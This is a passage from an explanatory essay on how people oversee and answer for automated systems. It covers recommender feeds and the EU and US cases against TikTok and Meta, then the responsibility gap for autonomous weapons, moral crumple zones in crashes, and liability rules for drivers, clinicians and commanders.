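People oversee recommender systems mainly by choosing what the software tries to maximise and by measuring its effects on large groups of users. An officer who spends only 20 seconds on each target still looks at every name, but no company could review every choice in a video feed, because a large app makes billions of them a day and viewers see many almost at once.

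### How a feed chooses

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how a video app usually chooses which clips to show a user. A fast, rough program first narrows millions of clips to a few hundred candidates, such as those watched by people with a similar viewing history. A slower model then predicts how long the user would watch each candidate and, in many apps, whether they would click, like, comment or share. The software combines these predictions into a score for each clip and puts the highest first. It also records what the user does next, and engineers train the next version of the model on those records.

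A post's score depends on weights that people choose. Twitter, now X, published its weights in 2023. A predicted like was worth 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a complaint to the moderators −369. A pleasant post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply would have scored about 0.12. A quarrelsome post with a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply would have scored about 0.42. With a 1 in 2,000 chance of a complaint as well, the quarrelsome post would have scored about 0.23 and still ranked higher.

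YouTube's engineers ranked videos by expected watch time because ranking by clicks had favoured misleading videos that people soon abandoned. But watch time doesn't indicate why someone watched. If one teenager watches a weight-loss video because she enjoys it, and another because it upsets her and she can't look away, the app receives the same signal from both and offers them more like it.

### Why nobody approves each item

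If an app makes a billion recommendations a day, having a person review each one for five seconds would take about 1.39 million hours of work a day. That would require about 174,000 people working eight hours every day without breaks, and the expense of each check would far outweigh the harm most bad suggestions do to the viewer.

The viewer is also a better judge of a single clip than any reviewer, since she knows what she likes and can skip what she doesn't in a second. How much she oversees depends on the design. When she taps a thumbnail, she is in the loop for that choice. With autoplay, the next clip starts unless she stops it, so she is only on the loop and may not be paying attention.

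A company could instead approve each clip once, before anyone sees it. If users uploaded 20 million clips a day and a reviewer needed 30 seconds for each, about 21,000 people could do it. This would be expensive but imaginable, and it would catch a video of a beheading, but it would do little about harm that comes from repetition. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that European Commission officials investigating TikTok's feed deliberately studied videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules. One trend they cited was "what I eat in a day". A reviewer would rightly approve every one of these clips, but officials think that hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable teenager.

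### Where people step in

Changing a recommender system's objective affects every choice the software makes. From 2017, Facebook's ranking counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. According to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021), the company's data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero in 2020. Users then saw less misinformation, and their activity on the site didn't fall. Even a large team of reviewers could not have achieved this, but a few employees did it by changing one number, three years after the weighting was introduced.

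Companies normally test changes to a recommender system on some users and withhold them from others, to compare the two groups. Someone has to decide what to measure and when to stop the test. Martin recounts that Chase Nasca killed himself in February 2022, aged 16, and that his feed had been showing him one video after another about sadness and suicide. According to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg, he was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This doesn't establish that the feed caused his death or that the changes would have prevented it. Tests of feeds generally don't have consent from participants or their parents, or an outside board that could end them early. A medical trial of a safety measure would normally need such consent, and a large one would often have such a board.

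Moderators judge individual posts, but only the small share that software or users flag. If software flagged 1% of those 20 million clips and each took a minute to review, about 420 people could handle them. A platform can also send a clip to a moderator once its audience reaches a set size, so that moderators review the most widely seen clips.

Viewers have buttons such as "not interested", but these work less well than people assume. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a Mozilla Foundation study, used data from 22,722 volunteers on YouTube. Pressing "not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. In the error formula, the design keeps the viewer's *d* low even when she notices the machine's error and tries to correct it.

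### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but all except the smallest platforms must disclose their ranking criteria.

| Duty | What the platform must do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclose ranking criteria** (Article 27) | State the main criteria in its terms, and why some count for more | Few people read the terms, and criteria without weights explain little |
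| **Offer a feed without profiling** (Article 38) | Give users at least one feed that isn't based on a profile of them | The personalised feed can stay the default |
| **Assess and reduce risks** (Articles 34 and 35) | Study the risks yearly and before critical changes, then take effective measures | The platform examines itself |
| **Undergo audits** (Article 37) | Pay an independent firm to check its compliance every year | The platform picks the firm |
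| **Open data to researchers** (Article 40) | Give approved researchers the data they need to study these risks | Platforms can be slow or obstructive |

An option achieves little if people have to look for it, as the feed without profiling shows. Only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, according to an EU official quoted by POLITICO and cited in Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure*. Some of the others surely prefer the personalised feed, but it's hard to believe that all of them compared the two.

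The risk assessment is the most useful duty, because it requires the platform to examine effects that can't be seen in any single video. The Act lists the risks to study, including the spread of illegal content and effects on fundamental rights, elections, minors, and people's physical and mental health. If a platform found that its feed was showing some 14-year-olds 200 dieting videos a night, it would have to address this and keep evidence that the remedy worked.

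Outsiders need data to check such claims. According to Nairametrics' *EU rules TikTok’s addictive design breaches law, risks 6% global turnover fine* (2026), the Commission accused TikTok and Meta in October 2025 of making it difficult for researchers to access public data. In December it fined X, partly for blocking researchers. This was the first fine under the Act, and Computer Weekly's *European Commission* puts it at £104 million.

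### Film suggestions and social feeds

The label "low-stakes" fits some recommenders. A film service offers a few titles, and the viewer picks one and can stop watching if it's dull. A music recommender inside a toy can do similarly little harm. A social feed can use much the same software, but if clips last 15 seconds, the viewer sees 240 in an hour and chooses almost none of them.

| | Film or shopping suggestion | Social feed for a child | Social feed before an election |
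|---|---|---|---|
| **Who starts each item** | Usually the user | Usually the app | Usually the app |
| **Typical harm** | A dull evening or an unwanted purchase | Lost sleep; sometimes worsening anxiety or an eating disorder | False beliefs or hostility; possibly a changed vote |
| **Who bears it** | The user | The child and her family | Everyone whom the winner governs |
| **Can anyone undo it?** | Easily | Slowly, if at all | Rarely, after the vote |

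In February 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against the clothing retailer Shein, partly over points and similar rewards for using its app, according to *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026).

People who skip a video during an election campaign are still affected by the votes of those who watched it. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign on TikTok for the candidate who had come first. The European Commission then opened an investigation into how TikTok manages election risks, including those from its recommender. Nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed. A feed's effect on an election is harder to measure than the harm from a missed bleed, which eventually shows up in one patient, because it is spread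 over millions of voters who also watch television and talk to their families.

### Experiments that changed the feed

Researchers can estimate such effects by changing some people's feeds at random. Academics and Meta ran the largest set of these experiments during the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first, for three months. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. On Facebook, people with the new feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform and saw roughly half as much uncivil content, but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Their polarization and political knowledge didn't measurably change.

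In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut the share of posts from like-minded sources in 23,377 people's Facebook feeds from 54% to 36%. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ).

These results are evidence against the idea that a ranked feed quickly makes its users more extreme, but they don't settle the question. Three months is short compared with ten years of use. Everyone else's feeds stayed the same, so politicians and publishers still wrote posts to suit the ranking. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to reduce misinformation, so the comparison feed was better than usual.

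Later experiments on X did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, then moved them up or down the feed for ten days. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder. Americans' feelings towards the other party took roughly three years to shift that far. The experiment showed that outsiders can test a feed without the company's permission, but it didn't test whether the change in feelings lasts.

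Turning off a ranked feed may also fail to undo its effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 X users. Some were moved from the newest-first feed to the ranked one for seven weeks, and their opinions shifted towards conservative positions. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This may partly explain why the 2020 studies found little effect, since they switched the ranking off after years of use.

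### Small averages and harm to a few

A feed's average effect on wellbeing can be close to zero even if it badly harms a minority of users. Suppose a feed lowers the wellbeing of 1% of users by a full standard deviation, enough to move an average person into the unhappiest sixth, and doesn't affect the rest. On a platform with 50 million users, it would harm 500,000 people, but the average effect would be only 0.01 standard deviations. In an experiment with 10,000 people in each group, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.014, so the researchers would probably report no effect. They would need about 160,000 people in each group to detect the average effect reliably.

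The alternative is to look at the people most likely to suffer, which sometimes gives a different answer. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* reports that their happiness, depression and anxiety improved on average by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Among Instagram users, the gain came mainly from women under 25. That analysis was exploratory, and when researchers examine enough subgroups, one will stand out by chance.

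The election studies enrolled only adults, so they can't show that feeds are safe for 13-year-olds. The arithmetic doesn't show that feeds harm them either, because a tiny average effect is consistent with a feed harming a few people badly and with it harming nobody.

### The Commission's cases against addictive design

Isola describes addictive design as a combination of features that keep people using a service for as long as possible. Infinite scroll and autoplay remove the moments when people might stop, notifications bring them back, and the recommender occasionally shows a very good clip at unpredictable times, much as a slot machine pays out.

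The European Commission issued preliminary findings on such features against TikTok in February 2026 and against Instagram and Facebook in July. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's own risk assessment disregarded how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and the app's screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes similar criticisms of Meta and asks for autoplay and infinite scroll to be off by default, so that viewers would again decide whether to watch each clip.

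On 6 November 2026 the Commission went further and challenged the ranking itself. It found, again provisionally, that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of "rabbit holes", in which the feed offers more and more of whatever a person has lingered on. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, and Martin reports that they didn't need the exact algorithm. The investigators found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that "not interested" stopped working after a while. According to Report's *TikTok's algorithms deemed dangerous to mental health of EU users* (2026), this is because the software gives viewing time priority over a user's request to see less. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to recommend videos and to rely more on what users say they want.

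Ranking posts by users' stated preferences has some support. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared it with Twitter's ranking in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Twitter's ranking favoured angry posts that attacked the other side, and users didn't prefer the political posts it chose for them. Ranking by stated preference reduced the anger, though it may also have shown people more posts from their own side. It would help less when someone with an eating disorder sincerely asks for dieting videos. Most users also give little explicit feedback, so a feed that ignored viewing time would have little information about them and might be worse.

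None of these findings is final. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the Meta finding as contestable. A company can argue that the DSA requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures and never mentions infinite scroll, so the Commission is writing design rules that legislators never passed. But a list of forbidden features in the law would be out of date within a year or two, and a company could avoid it by using a feature that wasn't listed. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok can avoid a fine by offering changes that the Commission accepts, as it did in an earlier case about advertising.

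In September the Commission proposed a KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" leaves the same loophole as it does in data-protection law, because a platform could comply by adding one other signal with a tiny weight.

### The American trials

American plaintiffs have also challenged the design of platforms, partly because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said that using Instagram and YouTube from a young age had contributed to her depression and suicidal thoughts. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury, which wasn't unanimous, awarded her $6 million, 70% of it from Meta. In June a judge refused to overturn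 the verdict, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July.

A second Los Angeles case ended without a verdict because all four companies settled, the last of them during the trial, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). The plaintiffs were two teenagers who said they had started using YouTube as early as age 3. In New Mexico, where the state had also accused Meta of concealing child sexual exploitation, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and in August a judge added $567 million, mostly to pay for treatment of young people. WLRN's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that Meta will appeal.

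Meta settled the largest case with 51 attorneys general, also in August, after about a week of trial. It will pay at least $12.2 billion and up to $17.1 billion, depending on whether its rivals accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Spread over ten years, that is 2–3% of Meta's 2025 profit each year. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

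The changes to the product probably matter more than the money. Under-18s will have a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram, which only a verified parent can change, and no access to most features between midnight and 6 a.m. The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement* explains why these defaults matter, citing an internal document from the Los Angeles trial which showed that only 1.1% of teenage users had turned on Meta's existing daily limit. Under-18s will also be able to have a non-personalised feed as their default, but only if they or a parent choose it. An independent auditor will check whether Meta has introduced the safety features and whether they work, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026). Article 14 of the AI Act does not require results to be measured in this way.

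One verdict and several settlements don't measure how much harm feeds do. A jury decides whether a product harmed one person, and a company may settle a weak case to avoid the risk of losing. Still, the trials revealed internal documents that no voluntary study would have included.

### The proposal to make feeds high-risk

In June 2023, the European Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, to adopt a position on the AI Act that would have classed some recommender systems as high-risk, alongside exam-scoring and credit software. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Parliament's summary of the vote, lists the recommenders of major social media platforms among the additions to the high-risk list. According to Deloitte, the text's reasoning was that platforms with so many users can strongly influence online safety, public opinion and elections. A recommender would have counted as high-risk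 only if it also posed a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, left recommenders out. The DSA already required the platforms concerned to assess and reduce risks and pay for audits, and the AI Act's preamble relies on those duties for AI built into very large platforms. Supporters of the Parliament's text could answer that their version would have added requirements on data quality, technical documentation and human oversight.

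Article 14 human oversight would have added the least. TikTok's engineers can already stop or change the recommender at any time, and an overseer with a stop button wouldn't notice that one teenager in a hundred was getting worse. The documentation would have been more useful, since a regulator could have seen which signals the company used and why. Leaving feeds out was therefore defensible as a choice between two sets of duties. The exclusion is poor evidence that feeds are harmless, although the phrase "minimal risk" can give that impression.

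The July 2026 amendments extended the supervision of the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models, to AI systems that form part of very large platforms and search engines, according to White & Case. The Commission now enforces both the DSA and the AI Act against the largest feeds, so what it learns from a DSA investigation may help it judge the software under the AI Act. But the amendments didn't change the recommender's risk tier under the AI Act, so the AI Office has few duties to enforce. Its strongest tool is the ban on manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age. The ban applies only where the practice distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. If a feed harms some teenagers but doesn't meet that test, the Commission still has to rely on the DSA.

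## Who answers for harm when a machine decides

Human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. After a death or a false accusation, people want somebody who can explain what happened and, if necessary, take the blame. Many also think a machine shouldn't choose whom to kill, even if it chooses well.

### The responsibility gap

People normally blame whoever makes or operates a machine for the harm it does. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that this is fair only if those people can predict the machine's behaviour. A lift owner who skips inspections can foresee that a cable may snap. But if a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, even in principle. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some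 of the harm they do.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes trial. Sparrow considered whom a court could try instead:

- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. They also built it to make choices they hadn't programmed, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
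- **The commander** accepted a risk when she sent it out, as she would with artillery. But the more the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the less her order determines what happens.
- **The aircraft** can't be a defendant unless a court could punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer. A machine that could suffer like a person would deserve the same concern as a soldier, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

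Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who has enough will of his own to escape his commander's control but too little understanding to deserve punishment. He thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, because otherwise an army treats its enemies "like vermin". He therefore considers it unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer machines than it first seems to. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and that officers could answer for them. Officers can also answer for a Phalanx gun, whose crew decides when to switch it to automatic.

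Matthias's premise is also too weak to support his conclusion. The owner of a vicious dog can't predict which visitor it will bite, but he knows that it bites. A company with 3,000 driverless taxis can't predict its next crash, but it can estimate how many it will have in a year. People can fairly blame the company for releasing the cars if it expected too many crashes or never made an estimate.

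Some harm occurs even when the company tested carefully and the risk was worth taking. Nobody deserves blame for it, just as nobody deserves blame for a rare side effect of a good vaccine. Societies deal with such cases by compensating the victim. The lack of anyone to blame is more troubling in Sparrow's example because the killing was deliberate, and compensating the families of the murdered prisoners wouldn't be enough.

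### Accepting blame in advance

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for everything done in a war, but propose a way to fill the responsibility gap. A person of high enough standing, such as a general or a defence minister, could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Sparrow worried that an army would unfairly punish an officer for things she couldn't control, but someone who volunteers has less reason to complain.

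People can take on a debt by agreeing to it, but they probably can't take on guilt that way. If a minister promises to go to prison for any massacre a drone carries out, imprisoning her keeps the promise but doesn't make her a murderer. The victims' families would still not know who had done wrong. The promise would be useful mainly beforehand, because a minister who might go to prison would have a strong reason to refuse a weapon she had doubts about.

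Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that armies don't need a single volunteer to take responsibility, because the chain of command already distributes it. The officers who approve a drone for service, set its search area and launch it would each answer for their own decision. This is closer to how people judge other large organisations than relying on one volunteer. It leaves a gap in responsibility only if every officer acted reasonably and the drone still committed an atrocity. Even then, somebody can certainly answer for the army's next decision, whether to keep using the drone.

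Accepting responsibility in advance works well for compensating victims financially. In 2015 Volvo promised to accept full liability for crashes that happened while its cars were driving themselves. The American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for its misdiagnoses. A victim can collect from a company that has accepted liability without proof that a particular engineer was at fault.

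### Dignity and the decision to kill

The philosopher Peter Asaro, drawing on the idea of due process, argued in 2012 that killing is legitimate only if a person has weighed the reasons for it. A court doesn't replace the judge with a program that predicts verdicts, even an accurate one, because the accused is entitled to have someone consider the case. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for states to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots. He thought that a machine, which can't die and has no morality, shouldn't have the power of life and death over people. He later argued that such a weapon reduces the person it targets to data and leaves them nobody to appeal to for mercy.

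The dignity argument applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians, and it doesn't depend on the machine's error rate. Suppose an army mistakenly kills 12 civilians in a month when a person approves every strike, and would kill 8 if software chose the targets. Someone who holds the dignity view strictly must still prefer human approval. The four additional people killed would presumably disagree, and so would many people who find the argument attractive in the abstract.

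Critics also doubt that autonomous weapons differ morally from other weapons. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, later argued that using them fails to express respect for the enemy, or expresses contempt. A 2016 reply, also titled *Robots and Respect*, calls the contrast with accepted weapons an illusion. An artillery crew shelling a wood doesn't consider the individual men in it and can't see if one of them tries to surrender.

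Defenders can accept this and conclude that some accepted weapons are wrong too. Sparrow had already said so of anti-personnel mines in 2007, because nobody decides whom a mine kills. The artillery case is harder for them, because a commander who sends a drone to search the wood makes much the same judgment as one who shells it, that the attack is worth the deaths. The two cases differ only in degree, and the difference grows the longer the drone operates alone and the larger the area it covers.

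Under this argument, some strikes that a person approves are also wrong. If dignity requires someone to weigh the reasons for a killing, an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male hasn't met that requirement.

### Why few people say this about cars

Hardly anyone claims that a pedestrian killed by a driverless car would have died with more dignity if a person had been driving. Consent doesn't explain this, since the child a Waymo hit in Santa Monica never agreed to the risk.

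Intention better explains why people raise the dignity argument against weapons more than against cars. A car that kills someone has failed, and its engineers are trying to prevent such deaths, whereas a weapon that kills a soldier has usually worked. Two cases support this explanation. Few people object on grounds of dignity to the Phalanx gun, which fires at missiles without anyone's approval. But the dignity argument comes up as soon as a car's software might have to choose among people. Germany's Road Traffic Act forbids the software to weigh people by personal characteristics such as age when a crash is unavoidable and the car can only choose whom to endanger.

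It also matters who bears the risk. Officials who license robotaxis cross the streets those cars drive on, and the people at risk are largely those who stand to gain from safer roads. The people a weapon endangers usually live in another country and have no vote on whether it is used. That is a reason for international rules, even for someone unconvinced by the dignity argument.

### The right to contest a decision

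People can object when software refuses them a loan or a benefit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

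Regulators' guidance says that a decision still counts as "solely" automated if its human reviewer is only a token one. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the German credit agency SCHUFA's argument that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it.

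A right to contest also improves accuracy, because applicants have information that the software lacks. Suppose software refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. If half of those 50 object, along with a tenth of the other 950, a reviewer gets 120 cases, and about 21% of them are errors, compared with 5% of all refusals. Reviewing those cases is a much better use of her time than checking everyone. But the other 25 people wrongly refused never object, perhaps because they don't know they can, so an agency still needs to check some uncontested refusals.

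The right to contest automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR has little effect on the four uses in this comparison. A pedestrian can't contest a crash, and the target of a strike can't contest the strike. In medicine, a clinician normally decides whether to act on the software's output, and one recommended video rarely affects anyone significantly. The right matters most when the harm comes from a decision that an official can reverse.

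### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person ends up protecting the system's reputation.

In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge of the water level and thought there was too much, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the core melted, and newspapers blamed human error.

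Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over to the pilots, and they stalled the plane. The two junior pilots had mostly flown aircraft in which pilots monitor more than they steer. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so this one had not malfunctioned, which left only the pilots to blame. The UN rule for level 3 cars creates a similar risk of blaming the driver, since a car that gives her ten seconds' warning has met that part of the rule whether or not she manages to take over in time.

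Operators are not always blamed when a machine causes harm. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses when technicians typed commands quickly. The technicians couldn't have known about the overdoses, since the screen showed that the machine had delivered no dose. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had traced them to the manufacturer. Elish expects operators to become crumple zones mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when the operator is the most visible person.

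An operator who made mistakes is still in a crumple zone if her share of the blame is larger than her share of the control.

### Drivers

By that test, the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe was partly a crumple zone. She wasn't watching the road, but Uber had given her a job that people can't do well for long. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

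A civil jury can divide fault among several parties. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

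In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla hadn't restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and hadn't done enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla replied that no driver-assistance system could have prevented the crash, and pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

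| | Amount |
|---|---|
| **Compensation the jury set for the victims** | $129 million |
| **Tesla's 33% of it** | About $42.6 million |
| **Punitive damages, against Tesla alone** | $200 million |
| **Tesla's total** | About $243 million |

McGee had already settled with the victims, so he wasn't a defendant and won't pay his share of the award (The Express Tribune, 2025). The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In September the victims' lawyers argued that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot misled McGee about the car's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Curley reported that Tesla was urging the appeals court to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness. No ruling had been reported by early December.

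The jury's split seems reasonable. McGee had far more control over the car than the Air France pilots had over their instruments, and Tesla decided where the feature would work and how easily a driver could stop watching. But the victims here were bystanders, and Marquette University Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver. In most states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing, so the company would pay nothing for its own third and the driver would still bear the whole loss.

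### Britain's user-in-charge

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out in advance who is responsible. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, ready to step in immediately. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software company, which answers for how the car drives. A person in the driving seat while the system is on is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, even if it runs a red light or kills someone.

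She keeps the duties that don't concern driving, such as insurance and children's seatbelts, and has to stay awake and fit to take over. She loses her immunity if the car asks her to take over and she hasn't done so by the end of the transition period. But the car's authorisation requires it to deal safely with a missed deadline, and if it fails to, she remains immune for what results.

The Act also covers a half-aware driver who has just taken the wheel. If the car enters a bend too fast, hands control to her and then leaves the road, she is immune unless her own driving fell below what one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". Courts would have to decide what a competent driver can do a few seconds after looking up, which the takeover experiments suggest is little.

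A human driver who kills through dangerous driving can go to prison. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the company behind a self-driving car instead faces fines, orders to put things right and the loss of its authorisation, and a single traffic infraction is enough for the government to act. The new criminal offences for companies mainly concern hiding or misstating safety information. According to the government's notes to the Act, separate inspectors will investigate crashes without assigning blame. Matthias might call this a responsibility gap that Parliament created on purpose. It is probably a good arrangement, because the risk of losing its authorisation gives a company a strong reason to fix faults, and prosecuting companies that hide or misstate safety information protects the evidence regulators need.

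None of this helps anyone yet. The government published draft safety principles in June 2026, and it can't authorise any car until Parliament approves a final version. The full regulations are due in late 2027. Meanwhile, Uber and Wayve, a British self-driving company, began offering rides in London on 3 September 2026 with a safety driver in each car. A 2018 law makes insurers pay victims of a self-driving car without proof of negligence, but only if nobody has to monitor the car. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), by the London law firm Anthony Gold, concludes that the safety driver's presence probably rules this out. An injured pedestrian might then have to prove that the driver was careless or the software defective, which would make compensation harder to get.

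### Clinicians

A doctor can be held liable for following AI or for ignoring it. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *JAMA* in 2019 that American malpractice law protects doctors who give standard care. If a doctor follows an unusual recommendation from the software and the patient is harmed, she may be liable. If she ignores it and gives standard care, she is usually safe, even if the software was right. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they already planned to do, although AI can improve care only when it changes what they do.

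Juries may have the opposite effect. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Half sided with the patient when the software had also missed the bleed, compared with 73% when the software had flagged it. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to act on every flag, which would catch more bleeds but also cause more needless scans. In the error formula, fear of a lawsuit raises both *d* and *f*.

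Records make this worse for the clinician. The Nairobi tool requires her to acknowledge each red alert, which proves that she saw it, but it keeps no comparable record of how many poor alerts had taught her to click through. A hospital could reduce the unfairness by recording the alerts' error rate alongside her response.

Whether a clinician is a crumple zone depends on how much time and information she has. A radiologist with ten minutes and the original images has real control and can fairly be expected to use it. An insurer's doctor who signs a denial every second or two contributes a medical licence but very little judgment. If software can act without a clinician, the company behind it has to take on the clinician's responsibility, as Doctronic's malpractice insurance is meant to ensure.

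### Commanders

Under the law of war, a commander answers for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The rule doesn't fit a weapon, because a drone can't commit a crime. The commander can answer only for her own decisions, such as launching a drone over a crowded town when she knows it can't tell civilians from combatants.

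Most war crimes also require intent or something close to it, so even a terrible mistake is rarely a crime. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges, because its investigation found that the crew hadn't known it was a hospital. Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen and objects only to weapons that make them typical. But people made every decision in the Kunduz attack, so human control doesn't guarantee that anyone will stand trial.

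Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", an idea borrowed from civil law, under which a state would pay for serious violations by its autonomous weapons whether or not anyone intended them. This resembles what Volvo promised for its cars, and it would give governments a financial reason to test weapons carefully. But it would be hard to find a court that could make a powerful state pay.

The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted reprimanded over the F-18 comes close to Elish's description, since the Army had taught its crews to trust the system. An analyst who approves targets from a list would be in a worse position. Her name is on each approval, while the officer who chose the software's minimum score may never appear in the file. To hold the right people responsible, an army would have to record that choice, and who made it, as carefully as it records the strikes.

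### Users and parents

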